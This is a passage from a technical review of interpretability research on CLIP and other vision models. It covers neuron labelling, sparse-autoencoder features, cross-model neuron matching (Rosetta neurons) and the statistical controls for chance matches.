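Nobody can inspect tens of thousands of neurons closely, so researchers have automated the naming. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, use CLIP itself to label the neurons of any vision model. Their program first computes how well each word in a long list fits each picture in a large collection, using the dot product of CLIP's vectors for the two. It then records how strongly each picture activates the neuron and gives the neuron the word whose pattern of fit is most similar to its pattern of activation. One way to score the similarity between a word $c$ and neuron $k$ is

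$$\text{sim}(c,k)=\log \mathbb{E}\left[p(c\mid B_k)\right]-\lambda\log p(c)$$

where $B_k$ is the set of pictures that activate the neuron most. The first term is high when the word suits those pictures, and the second lowers the score of words that suit almost any picture, by an amount that $\lambda$ controls.

In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) applied this program to CLIP, DINOv2, a transformer trained on labelled images, and one trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures. All four models have the same overall design, with twelve layers. The researchers labelled 768 units per layer using 113,305 pictures and a list of 20,000 common English words, then kept the labels that scored above the average for their layer. In CLIP, about 309 units per layer kept their labels.

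Colours dominated the early layers of all four models, and objects and living things dominated the late ones. CLIP stood out for its units representing activities such as golf and cooking, which made up about a quarter of its labelled units in late layers. Dorszewski and colleagues suggest this is because captions often describe what people are doing.

Region and brand neurons are much harder to find in these results. The category for places contains "Scotland", but also "library" and "cabin", so its size is a poor guide to the number of country units. DINOv2, which was trained without captions, has a peak in this category in its middle layers. A category for names contains "fujifilm" and "firefox", but the summary pools words from all the models, so it doesn't show which models these came from. The researchers published the label of every unit online, so someone could check the labels and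 then count countries and brands in each model.

Some labels are wrong because the program always picks the best-fitting word, even when no word fits well. Oikarinen and Weng had people judge the labels, and according to Dorszewski and colleagues, about 55–80% were fitting, while 20–30% of neurons had no simple description. The threshold removes some bad labels, but because it is an average, a similar share of units passes in every layer, regardless of label quality.

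A more serious problem for questions of recurrence is that the neuron labels for every model come from CLIP. If CLIP strongly associates cameras with Fujifilm, a camera neuron in DINOv2 could also be labelled "fujifilm". The two models would then appear to share a brand neuron because CLIP was used to label both.

The choice of units also matters. Dorszewski and colleagues labelled the 768 outputs of each MLP, not the 3,072 neurons inside it. Ghiasi and colleagues had little success interpreting the narrower vectors in a transformer, so these outputs may be a bad place to look for clean concepts. The choice of pictures matters too, because a program can identify a neuron for a company's logo only if the collection contains that logo. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* tested a convolutional CLIP with a million web pictures from LAION, which may partly explain why it could identify specific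 written words.

### Countries and accidents with and without captions

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) report the transformer features that most clearly resemble the 2021 region neurons. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on layer 11 of CLIP's ViT-B/16, using ImageNet pictures, and looked at the image patches that most activated individual features.

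One feature responds to views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the tile pattern of the pavement at Copacabana Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. A second responds to the Brandenburg Gate and other German symbols, but not to the Belgian flag, which has the same three colours as the German one. A third responds to symbols of the United States, including a portrait of George Washington, but not to a portrait of Louis XIV. The images that do not activate these features make the labels more convincing than the top-activating images alone would, because they rule out some simpler explanations, such as "South America" or "old portrait". A fourth feature responds to car crashes, plane crashes and cartoons of crashes.

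The researchers then trained an autoencoder of the same size on DINOv2 and searched it for counterparts. The feature closest to the Brazil one responded to their Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet pictures that activated it most showed lamps. The feature closest to the accident one responded to only some of the examples. Stevens and colleagues conclude that training on captions leads CLIP to form cultural and abstract concepts that training on pictures alone does not produce.

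Photos of the Brandenburg Gate and of a beer tent at Oktoberfest look quite different, but captions for both are likely to contain the word "Germany" or "German". Representing this shared connection therefore helps a model match pictures with captions. It does not help DINOv2, which trains without captions, unless the two subjects share something visible, such as a flag. If country features appear whenever a model learns from captions and are missing whenever it does not, captions are probably the cause.

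The missing Brazil feature in DINOv2 is weak evidence about the effect of captions, because DINOv2 learned from different pictures as well as without captions. Its autoencoder may have split Brazil into several features, or ImageNet may have had too few Brazilian pictures for it to learn one. Brazil might also be decodable from DINOv2 without a dedicated unit. The search also favored CLIP, because the researchers explored CLIP's features until they found interesting ones and then checked whether DINOv2 had the same ones. Nobody first looked for abstract features in DINOv2. Later studies avoid this bias by matching features numerically across encoders.

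The country features are good evidence for dedicated units in a transformer. It remains unclear whether they respond to written names, as the 2021 region neurons do, because the article does not report showing either model the word "Brazil".

### Colours and written words

A study of colour does test written words properly, although it does not use a later model. Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025), in *Color in Visual-Language Models*, examined a convolutional version of CLIP with pictures based on the Stroop test, in which people have to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. They made 495,000 pictures by combining eleven colour words with different font colours and backgrounds, so that the word, its font and its background never agreed. For each neuron they took the pictures that activated it most and computed the share of activation that belongs to colour $c$:

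$$f_c=\frac{\text{activation on pictures with colour } c}{\text{activation on all the pictures}}$$

They calculated this share separately for the written word, the font colour and the background colour. A neuron that ignored the writing would have a share of about 1/11 for each word. A neuron counted as multimodal only if it had a high share for the same colour in all three roles. For example, a "red" neuron responds to the word "red" in blue letters and to other words in red letters.

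Some neurons met this standard, and they appeared in earlier layers than the concept neurons reported in 2021. Arias and colleagues think this is because colour is a simpler concept than a person or a place. Neurons that responded only to a colour word became more common towards the end of the network. The model as a whole also tended to go by the word. When asked for the font colour of words on a white background, it chose the written colour for 81% of the pictures and the font colour for 17%.

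The design suits a study of recurrence because the researchers fixed the categories in advance and sorted the neurons of every layer into them. Others could run the same pictures through OpenCLIP or SigLIP and compare the counts, but they would also have to fix the minimum share for placing a neuron in a category, which the article leaves vague.

The table compares the five studies that name units inside CLIP.

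| Study | Model | Layers and units | Labelling | Number of units | Written words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghiasi and colleagues | CLIP transformer from a public library | 5 and 10 of 12, MLP neurons | By eye | Number inspected not given | Not tested |
| Gandelsman and colleagues | OpenAI's ViT-B/32 | Mainly 8–10 of 12, MLP neurons | Texts fitted to each neuron's effect | 3,072 per layer | Not tested |
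| Dorszewski and colleagues | CLIP transformer | All 12, MLP outputs | Automatic | 9,216 | Not tested |
| Stevens and colleagues | OpenAI's ViT-B/16 | 11 of 12, autoencoder features | By eye | 24,576, number inspected not given | Not tested |
| Arias and colleagues | Convolutional CLIP | All convolutional blocks | Fixed colour categories | Total not given | Tested |

Only one study in the table tested written words, and it used the kind of network in which researchers first found multimodal neurons. The searches in transformers found evidence of dedicated units for a few visual themes and countries, but did not test whether those units also respond to written words, so it is still unknown whether they are multimodal.

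### People, emotions and brands

No one appears to have published an inventory of person, emotion or brand neurons for OpenCLIP, SigLIP or MetaCLIP. The main reason may be that few people have looked, so these models could still contain such neurons. The evidence mostly concerns whole models or other kinds of network.

For concepts of specific people, the best evidence is that they can be decoded from the model's output. In *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024) started from random noise and adjusted an image until its CLIP vector was as close as possible to that of a chosen caption. With the caption "Hugh Jackman" and OpenAI's ViT-B/16, this produced a recognisable picture of the actor. The image encoder must therefore carry information about his appearance, but the method uses only the final output, so it cannot show whether a single neuron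 holds that information.

Kazemi and colleagues also generated pictures from celebrity names using OpenCLIP models of the same size as OpenAI's. With OpenAI's model, a safety filter flagged many of the pictures as sexual or otherwise unsafe, including 94 out of 100 for one actress. Far fewer were flagged with a model trained on LAION-2B, but the number was higher with one trained on the older LAION-400M. So models with the same architecture can represent the same person but associate different things with her. If these models have neurons for her, the neurons might respond differently, since the person neurons found in 2021 also responded to things associated with the person.

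The same method produces pictures for emotions. The caption "an interested person" gave a face with enlarged ears, as if the person were listening closely. Searches for single emotion units, however, have mostly been in other networks. *Emotion Across Speech and Faces* (2026) cites several studies of emotion-sensitive neurons in models that process audio and language. *TinyEmo* (2024) reports units that specialise in particular sentiments, but they are in a projector, an extra network added to the image encoder, so they do not show what contrastive training produces.

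There is even less evidence for brand neurons. The closest examples in these studies are units with labels such as "fujifilm", and nobody has tested whether these units respond to a company's logo, name and products. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) includes SigLIP in a study of autoencoder features, but it uses pictures of birds and everyday objects, and its purpose is to test how well people and programs can interpret features.

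### Lucky fits and how to catch them

Suppose a researcher looks for a Brazil neuron using five pictures of Brazil and five of other places, and accepts any neuron that responds more strongly to every Brazilian picture than to any of the others. There are 252 ways to choose five pictures out of ten, so a neuron with random responses passes with probability 1/252. About 146 of the 36,864 MLP neurons in ViT-B/32 would pass by chance.

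With ten pictures of each kind, the expected number of neurons that match by chance falls to 0.2. But a researcher who would have accepted a neuron for any of fifty countries has to multiply that by fifty, which gives about ten. Choosing the label after seeing the pictures has a similar effect, because it is like trying many labels at once. False matches are even more likely with real neurons, because their responses are not random. If the Brazilian pictures contain more beaches than the others, any neuron that responds to beaches could be mistaken for a Brazil neuron.

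*Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) describes a search for neurons in CLIP's image encoder that are selective for shape or colour. The search used 500 synthetic pictures of one to five objects each and returned the neurons that ranked highest for selectivity. Some neuron will always rank first, so its score on the pictures used for the ranking is weak evidence of how selective it is, especially when there are few pictures.

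The simplest protection is to choose the neuron with one set of pictures and test it on another. In the example above, a neuron that passed by luck has only a 1 in 252 chance of passing again on ten new pictures. The beach neuron would still pass, however, if the new Brazilian pictures also showed more beaches. To exclude it, the second set must include near misses, such as beaches outside Brazil and Brazilian streets far from the sea. Stevens and colleagues tested one near miss, the Argentine flag, but with only a handful of pictures.

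Chiaburu and colleagues automated a held-out test for autoencoder features in SigLIP, DINOv2 and an ordinary vision transformer. A captioning program describes each part of a picture. For each feature, a language model receives the descriptions from five of its ten top pictures, along with each part's activation, and proposes a label. A language model then receives only the label and the descriptions of ten new pictures, the other five top pictures and five random ones, and predicts the activations. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. A label that is vague or fits only the first five pictures should score badly.

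This method guards well against labels invented to suit a few examples, and Chiaburu and colleagues checked it in a user study. It is less reliable at distinguishing a Brazil feature from a South America feature, because five random pictures are unlikely to include anything from Argentina. The captions can also omit important details, such as when the program writes "a flag" without saying whose.

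Other measures do not seem to be a substitute for the prediction test used by Chiaburu and colleagues. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) developed a score for how monosemantic a unit is and based their benchmark on a large user study. Chiaburu and colleagues compared this score and several common measures of autoencoder quality with their test, and found that the measures did not correlate with the test or with one another. Two studies that use different measures could therefore give different results about which model has the cleaner concept units.

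Another kind of test changes the model or its input and checks whether the label predicts the result. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that coherent top images do not show that a feature affects the model's behavior. When Stevens and colleagues suppressed a feature for blue feathers while CLIP processed an image of a blue jay, a classifier built on CLIP changed its answer to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. They report such experiments for birds' markings and, in DINOv2, for things like sand, but not for the country features.

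Gandelsman and colleagues used their neuron labels to predict CLIP's mistakes. If the neurons that separate dogs from deer also respond to some unrelated object, adding that object to a picture of a dog should make CLIP classify it as a deer. They generated such pictures with an image model, and CLIP misclassified about 23 out of 100 on average, compared with 0.3 when the words for the added objects came from randomly chosen neurons. For ships and trucks, the figure was about 6. Because the experiment used groups of 100 neurons, it supports the labels as a whole more than any single label.

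Switching off a single neuron would be a more direct test, but a negative result would be hard to interpret. Gandelsman and colleagues note that many neurons in CLIP encode the same concept and that others compensate for a missing one, and *TinyEmo* reports the same for the units in its projector. A real Brazil neuron could therefore fail this test because the model has other neurons that encode Brazil.

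## Pairing neurons by their responses to the same images

Label-free matching pairs neurons from two models when their responses to the same images rise and fall together. It does not require searching for named concepts, and any naming comes afterwards.

Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues introduced the version described here in *Rosetta Neurons* (2023). They named the paired units after the Rosetta Stone, which carries the same text in different languages. In 2026, Dravid and colleagues adapted the method to large transformers.

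### The procedure

Both models process the same images, and each neuron produces a map of activations for each image. The maps often differ in size between models, such as 9×9 in RN50x4 and 7×7 in ViT-B/32, so the researcher enlarges the smaller map to match the larger one by bilinear interpolation, which computes each new point as a weighted average of its neighbours. For transformers, Dravid and colleagues leave out the class token because it has no position in the image.

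The next step puts all neurons on the same scale. From each activation the researcher subtracts the neuron's mean over all images and positions, then divides by its standard deviation. The similarity of neuron $u$ in model A and neuron $v$ in model B is the Pearson correlation

$$r(u,v)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,p}\frac{a_u(i,p)-\mu_u}{\sigma_u}\cdot\frac{b_v(i,p)-\mu_v}{\sigma_v}$$

where $a_u(i,p)$ and $b_v(i,p)$ are the two activations for image $i$ at position $p$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations, and $N$ is the number of images times the number of positions. The correlation is 1 if the two neurons always rise and fall in proportion, and near 0 if their responses have no linear relation. A neuron whose activations are a hundred times larger than another's can still correlate perfectly with it.

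The researcher computes this number for every pair of neurons, across all layers, because two models may represent the same thing at different depths. For two models the size of ViT-B/32, with 36,864 MLP neurons each, that makes about 1.4 billion correlations. Most neurons have a closest match in the other model, even if the resemblance is poor. To filter out weak pairs, the method keeps only mutual nearest neighbours. A neuron that responds to any dark background might be the closest match for hundreds of neurons in the other model, but it has only one closest match itself, so at most one of those pairs survives. The 2026 study used this rule, while the 2023 study required only that each neuron be among the other's five most similar.

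Including positions in the sum makes the test stricter. If one model's Spider-Man neuron is active over his mask and another's over the emblem on his chest, their maps overlap little and correlate weakly, even though both neurons respond to the same pictures. The alternative is to reduce each map to one number per image, as Goh and colleagues did when they measured responses to Trump. That would probably suit concept neurons better, but it would also pair neurons that respond to different things that usually appear together.

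### One partner or several

Pairing units by correlation predates CLIP. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four networks on ImageNet, using a slightly modified version of AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier. The networks differed only in their random starting weights, and their accuracies were all between 58.65% and 58.84%. To find out whether the networks had learned the same units, the researchers took two of them and correlated their units' responses to ImageNet's validation images, layer by layer.

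They formed pairs in two ways. Semi-matching gives each unit in the first network its most similar unit in the second, even if several units end up with the same partner. One-to-one matching gives every unit a partner of its own and picks the assignment with the highest total correlation. For two layers of $N$ units each, the average correlations are

$$s_{\text{semi}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\max_j r_{ij}\qquad\text{and}\qquad s_{\text{one}}=\max_{\pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_i r_{i\,\pi(i)}$$

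where $\pi$ is a way of assigning each unit its own partner. For units with a close counterpart, the two methods mostly chose the same pair. Where they disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often much worse. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks may devote different numbers of units to the same subject. If one network has six units for faces and the other has five, one of the six ends up with a partner that has little to do with faces.

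The best pairs in the first layer correlated almost perfectly and the worst at about 0.3. Matches became much rarer deeper in the network. The share of units with no partner correlated above 0.5 was 17% in the first convolutional layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth and last. The 75% figure is the most relevant because CLIP's concept neurons are in its last convolutional layer, though AlexNet is a small classifier and the figure may not carry over to CLIP. The two AlexNet networks had the same design, data and objective, so if two CLIP-style models fail to match on some neuron, the random starting weights alone could be the reason.

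Replacing correlation with mutual information, which also captures nonlinear relationships, made little difference. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

The researchers also tried matching groups of units. In one experiment, they predicted each unit in one network from a weighted sum of the units in the other, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. An average of 4.7 units was enough to predict a unit in the first layer fairly well, and 2.5 in the second. In the last three convolutional layers, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and the researchers could not fully explain why. In another experiment, they sorted the units of both networks into clusters by correlation. One cluster contained four units from the first network and three from the second, all of which responded to green objects. One-to-one matching would leave at least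 one of those seven units without a partner, even though both networks have units that respond to green objects.

Networks of different sizes cause a further problem. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, imagine two networks, X and Y, with three neurons each and nothing in common, and a third network, Z, with copies of all six neurons. Every neuron in X has a perfect partner in Z, and so does every neuron in Y. Under semi-matching, X and Y therefore both score 1 against Z while scoring 0 against each other. A very wide model can in this way appear similar to any smaller one. To correct for this, they let each neuron divide its match among several partners:

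$$s_{\text{soft}}=\max_{P}\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,r_{ij}$$

In soft matching, the entries of $P$ cannot be negative, each row sums to $1/N_x$ and each column to $1/N_y$, where $N_x$ and $N_y$ are the sizes of the two networks. Every neuron in the larger network now has to be used, so X scores only 0.5 against Z. Soft matching is a good measure of how much two layers have in common overall. Mutual nearest neighbours are more useful for checking whether a particular neuron recurs, because they give a list of pairs that someone can inspect.

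### Shared concepts without matched neurons

Superposition lowers these correlations even when two models represent the same features. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) calculated the size of this effect in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*. Suppose a neuron in one model carries a single feature, its counterpart in the other model mixes $n$ features equally, and the features are uncorrelated. The correlation between the two neurons is then $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.58 for three features. If both neurons mix two features and share only one of them, the same arithmetic gives 0.5.

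Longon and his co-authors checked that this happens in practice by training small networks to store 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons, each from two random starting points. With 32 neurons, both networks represented nearly all the features. Yet almost no neuron in one network combined the features similarly to any neuron in the other, with similarities mostly below 0.5. They then matched the features of sparse autoencoders.

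A low correlation therefore does not show that the second model lacks the concept. A linear probe could settle that.

Theory also gives conditions under which matching should succeed completely. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, assume that the data come from $n$ underlying variables, most of them near zero at any moment, and that a network with exactly $n$ neurons learns to classify the data. If activations cannot be negative and training favours small ones, they prove that the best network has one neuron for each variable:

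$$h(z)=D\,P\,z$$

where $z$ is the list of variables, $P$ changes their order and $D$ multiplies each by a positive number. Order and scale make no difference to label-free matching, so every neuron in one such network would have a perfect partner in another. In simulations with ten random starts, networks came close to this result only when the variables were sparse and the outputs non-negative. The other networks recovered the variables as mixtures.

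CLIP does not satisfy these conditions. It probably represents many more concepts than any layer has neurons, and it is trained to match images to captions rather than to assign classes. The proof helps explain why dedicated neurons can recur, but it gives no estimate of how many of CLIP's neurons should recur.

### Rosetta neurons in eight models

In their 2023 study, Dravid and colleagues applied the method to CLIP itself. They chose five models that take an image as input and three that generate images.

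| Model | Kind | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Classifier | ImageNet |
| DINO-ResNet50 | Trained without labels | ImageNet |
| DINO-ViT | Trained without labels | ImageNet |
| MAE | Trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures | ImageNet |
| CLIP-ResNet50 | Trained on captions | WebImageText |
| BigGAN | Image generator | ImageNet |
| StyleGAN-XL | Image generator | ImageNet |
| StyleGAN2 | Image generator | LSUN cats or horses |

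The three generators are GANs, networks that turn a list of random numbers into a picture. A GAN cannot take a photograph as input, so the researchers recorded its internal activations as it generated 1,600 pictures, then passed the same pictures to the other models. For each of those models, they paired a neuron with one in the GAN if each was among the other's five most similar.

To extend the result to more than two models, the researchers kept only GAN neurons that had a partner in every other model. Each of these neurons and its partners make up one Rosetta unit, with the GAN neuron in effect serving as the common reference. Some units had almost identical maps, since a GAN may have several neurons for faces. The researchers therefore matched the GAN against itself by the same rule and merged units whose GAN neurons were near neighbours.

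About 50 shared concepts typically remained for each set of models and images. People appear in many of ImageNet's photographs of tench, a kind of fish, so the concepts for that class include a person's head, hand and shirt as well as the fish. Others are contours, shading and skin tone. The concepts for cats and dogs include noses and ears. The method found all of these without labels, including some that would be hard to name in advance.

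CLIP is the most informative of the eight models. Six of the other seven learned from ImageNet, so a neuron that those six share could result from ImageNet's particular selection of pictures. OpenAI trained CLIP on its own collection of captioned images, yet CLIP has counterparts for many of the same neurons. This is good evidence that some of CLIP's neurons for object parts, outlines and colours don't depend on ImageNet or on training with text.

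The study does not show whether CLIP's Spider-Man neuron recurs in other models. None of the shared concepts it describes is a particular person, country or brand. In the paper's four opening examples, the CLIP units seem to come from the second and third of the ResNet's four stages, while the multimodal neurons reported in 2021 are at the end of the fourth. The method can match neurons for any concept, but the images and the models compared with CLIP in this study made a multimodal match very unlikely.

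Dravid and colleagues also point out that correlation can mislead. In one picture of a dog whose tongue is not visible, neurons that appear to represent the tongue are active in both StyleGAN-XL and DINO-ResNet50 where the tongue would normally be. The two neurons may respond to the shape of the muzzle, which predicts a tongue well enough in most of the pictures, in which case their responses match but "tongue" is the wrong label for what they detect.

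### Testing the matches by editing pictures

The generators allowed a test that most matching studies lack. If neurons in CLIP and a GAN really stand for the same things, the activations of one model should help the other to produce a suitable picture. The researchers passed a photograph $I$ through a model such as CLIP and recorded the maps of its matched neurons. They then adjusted the GAN's input numbers $z$ until the maps of the GAN's own matched neurons looked similar:

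$$\min_z\;\left[-L_{\text{act}}(z,I)+\alpha L_{\text{reg}}(z)\right]$$

The term $L_{\text{act}}$ is the average similarity of the paired maps, and $L_{\text{reg}}$, with weight $\alpha$, keeps $z$ from becoming extreme. This procedure compares no pixels. Given photographs of dogs and a GAN that could generate only cats, it produced cats in the dogs' poses. It also turned sketches and cartoons into realistic pictures with the same layout.

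A quantitative test measured how well StyleGAN-XL could reproduce each of 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The baseline method compared the generated picture with the original using a standard measure of visual similarity. Adding the matched neurons raised PSNR, a measure of agreement between pixels in which higher is better, from 13.99 to 15.06 with matches from DINO-ResNet50, to 15.20 with matches from CLIP, and to 15.42 with matches across all the models. CLIP's matched neurons thus carry information about a picture's layout that a GAN can use. The test had no version with unmatched neurons or random pairs, so it does not show how much of the gain is due to the matching.

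Changing only one or two matched neurons also had recognisable effects. The researchers set those neurons' maps in the GAN to the lowest value and searched for a new $z$ that produced the altered maps. The new pictures showed a glass without its beer, a fountain with less water and a plate without food. Enlarging or shifting all the matched maps made the object grow or move.

These edits are better evidence of what a neuron represents than a gallery of its top pictures, because the rest of the scene stays roughly the same. They do not establish that the neuron itself produces the beer, because the researchers changed $z$, which affects the whole generator. They changed $z$ because changing neurons directly left visible flaws in the pictures. The edits also concern only the GAN neuron in each pair. Testing whether the matched CLIP neuron responds to beer in the same way would require running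 the edited pictures through CLIP and checking whether that neuron becomes less active.

### How the wrong neuron can win

An invented example shows how much the result depends on the choice of images. Model A has a multimodal Spider-Man neuron, $a$. Model B has a very similar neuron, $b_1$, and a purely visual one, $b_2$, which responds to pictures of Spider-Man but not to writing. Each neuron gives one number per image.

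| Image | $a$ | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of Spider-Man | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Drawing of Spider-Man | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| The word "spider" | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Dog | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Beach | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Street | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With all six images, $a$ has a correlation of 0.98 with $b_1$ and 0.77 with $b_2$, so the method correctly selects $b_1$. Without the picture of the word, the correlations are 0.984 and 0.996, so the method wrongly selects $b_2$. Only small variations in their responses to ordinary pictures are then left to distinguish the two neurons of model B.

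The strict form of the mutual rule might not help. If model A also has a purely visual neuron that responds exactly as $b_2$ does, then the nearest neighbour of $b_2$ is that neuron rather than $a$, and $a$ has no partner. The study would report that model B lacks a counterpart for A's Spider-Man neuron, although $b_1$ is an excellent one.

A few pictures of words may not be enough either. If each of the other five images appears 25 times and the word still appears once, the two correlations are practically equal, at 0.984. With more copies of the other images, $b_2$ again has the higher correlation. In this example, pictures of words change the match only if they make up at least about 0.8% of the set, or one for every 50 pictures of Spider-Man.

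### Images that show the concept in several forms

A fair test of a concept neuron therefore needs photographs, drawings and written names of the same concept, in proportions that let each form affect the correlation. The simplest safeguard is to compute the correlation separately for each form. In the example, $b_2$ would have a high correlation on photographs and drawings and a low one on written names, however many photographs the set contained.

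The 2023 matching study used images its GANs could generate, mostly of ordinary ImageNet subjects. In their 2026 matching study, Dravid and colleagues used 50,000 generated images, divided equally among ImageNet's categories. Neither set was designed to include famous people, brands or their written names.

Using generated images is a smaller problem. To check its effect, the 2026 study matched OpenCLIP with DINOv2 twice, once on real images and once on generated ones. With 25,000 to 50,000 images, the generated set yielded about 93% as many pairs as the real set, and about 80% of all the pairs found with either set appeared in both. The number of images also matters. When the researchers matched OpenCLIP with an image generator and gradually added images, the set of pairs stabilized only as the total approached 50,000.

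Even 50,000 pictures can be too few for a rare concept. If two neurons are strongly active for only one picture in the set, and it is the same picture, their responses will correlate almost perfectly, even if one neuron responds to Spider-Man and the other to skyscrapers at dusk. Distinguishing them takes many pictures of Spider-Man, plus similar pictures without him, such as the same skyline.

### A partner that could have learned the concept

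The partner model's training must also have included the concept and rewarded learning it. In the 2023 study, CLIP was the only model trained on captions, and every match had to include a neuron from a GAN. A GAN trained only on images of cats would not benefit from a neuron that links Australia's map, its wildlife and its written name. If CLIP and another caption-trained model had both contained such a neuron, the procedure would have discarded it because the GAN had no matching neuron.

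A vision-only model such as DINOv2 is still useful as a control. If one of its neurons closely matched a CLIP neuron on photographs, that would suggest the visual part of the CLIP neuron's behaviour does not need captions. Finding a match on written words requires a second model trained on captions.

The most direct way to look for the CLIP neurons described in 2021 would be to compare one of OpenAI's convolutional CLIP models with an OpenCLIP or SigLIP model, using a set of images that includes written names. None of the matching studies described here made this comparison. The main work would be assembling the images. Computing power is unlikely to be the obstacle, since Dravid and colleagues report that matching two models of around 100 million parameters takes about half an hour on eight graphics processors.

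### Matches that chance could not produce

Finally, a match has to be better than chance would produce, because chance affects correlations as well as searches for named concepts. If a neuron's responses to 100 images are random, and another model has 36,864 neurons whose responses are also random, the best correlation will typically be about 0.4. With 1,600 images it falls to about 0.1. Both figures assume normally distributed responses. Real neurons are often silent and occasionally very active, so their chance correlations can be higher.

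The requirement that two neurons choose each other is weaker protection than it seems. In a table of purely random similarities between $n$ and $m$ neurons, an entry belongs to a mutual pair if it is the highest of the $n+m-1$ entries in its row and column. The expected number of mutual pairs is therefore

$$\frac{nm}{n+m-1}$$

For two models with 1,000 neurons each, that is about 500 pairs. A count of matched neurons means little without a measurement of how many pairs turn up by chance in the same two models.

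Dravid and colleagues measured this in two ways. They ran the procedure on untrained networks and found very few pairs. They also shuffled the positions of one model's activations in trained networks before computing the correlations, so that each neuron kept its typical range of activity but no longer responded to the same input as its partner. The number of pairs fell to roughly 20 to 100, far below half the number of neurons, probably because a few neurons become the nearest neighbour of many others and each can belong to only one mutual pair. The 2023 study reports no such baseline for its 50 or so concepts, although its editing experiments make chance an unlikely explanation for the ones it tested.

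The shuffled data may set slightly too low a bar for a match, because the shuffling mixes up positions as well as images. Photographs tend to have their subject in the middle, and two neurons that simply respond to the centre of any picture would correlate in the real data but not in the shuffled data, so they would count as a genuine match. Shuffling whole images while leaving the positions in place would reveal these false matches.

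Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, examine the same problem for comparisons of whole layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest similarity. The expected maximum under chance can grow with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, so deeper models can look more alike merely because there are more layers to choose from. Their remedy is to shuffle the images $K$ times, repeat the entire search each time, and compute

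$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real data}}{K+1}$$

After this correction, much of the reported convergence between large models disappeared, but the models still agreed about which images are close neighbours of one another. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same approach and also repeats the choice of the best layers after every shuffle. For a concept neuron, the equivalent test is to search the whole partner model again after each shuffle of the images and record the best correlation. A Spider-Man match at 0.6 is convincing if the best match in a thousand shuffles is 0.2, but not if shuffled searches often reach 0.6.

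Controls using shuffled images and untrained networks cannot show whether the two models share neurons or only information. Khosla and Williams tested this by gradually rotating the activations of one network, which mixes the neurons but, as in the earlier colour example, leaves every feature as easy to decode. The soft-matching score fell steadily as the rotation increased, whereas it would have stayed the same if the networks shared information but had arbitrary neurons. The score fell in both early and late layers, and for networks with different starting weights, architectures (ResNet20 and VGG16) and training sets (CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, two collections of small labelled pictures).

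The networks were small classifiers, and the score averages over a whole layer, so the result does not apply to any particular concept neuron. But anyone can repeat the test on CLIP. If two Spider-Man neurons match no better than the best match after a random rotation, the two models share at most a decodable concept.

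## Neurons that OpenCLIP shares with other vision models as size grows

In a 2026 study, Dravid and colleagues repeated label-free matching at several model sizes to find out how the number of Rosetta neurons changes as networks grow. OpenCLIP was one of the three image encoder families they used, so the study is the best evidence so far on how much of a CLIP-style model recurs in separately trained networks. They also ran the analysis on language models with up to 30 billion parameters and found a similar pattern.

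### The models and their partners

The other two families, DINOv2 and Pixio, learned from pictures without captions. *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces Pixio, which learned by filling in hidden blocks of a picture. The encoders have from about 80 million to 5 billion parameters and from roughly 40,000 to 600,000 neurons.

The researchers paired each encoder with a diffusion model of about the same size. Diffusion models make pictures from noise, and the ones in this study did so in a single step. As with the GANs in the 2023 study, the test pictures had to come from the diffusion model. It generated 50,000 of them, spread evenly over ImageNet's categories.

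The table shows the five pairs that make up the OpenCLIP curve. The encoder sizes come from *EVA-CLIP* by Sun, Fang and colleagues (2023), who built the largest of the five.

| OpenCLIP model | Parameters in image encoder | Diffusion partner | The partner generates from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 86 million | pMF B/16 | An ImageNet category |
| ViT-L/14 | 304 million | pMF L/16 | An ImageNet category |
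| ViT-H/14 | 632 million | pMF H/16 | An ImageNet category |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 1.8 billion | Sana 1.6B | A written prompt |
| EVA-02-CLIP-E/14 | 4.4 billion | FLUX.2 klein 4B | A written prompt |

The type of partner model changes between the third and fourth rows. The pMF models, from *One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows* (2026), were trained from scratch on ImageNet without captions. Sana and Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein]* generate images from text, so they had to learn what words refer to. If the two largest OpenCLIP models share more neurons with their partners, part of the reason could be what those partners learned rather than model size. The DINOv2 curve avoids this problem because all its partners are pMF models, but it has only three points.

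The last OpenCLIP model was also trained differently from the others. Sun and colleagues started its image encoder from the weights of an existing model, EVA-02, then trained it on 4 billion samples from LAION-2B. The four smaller models were trained on 32 to 39 billion samples from the same collection.

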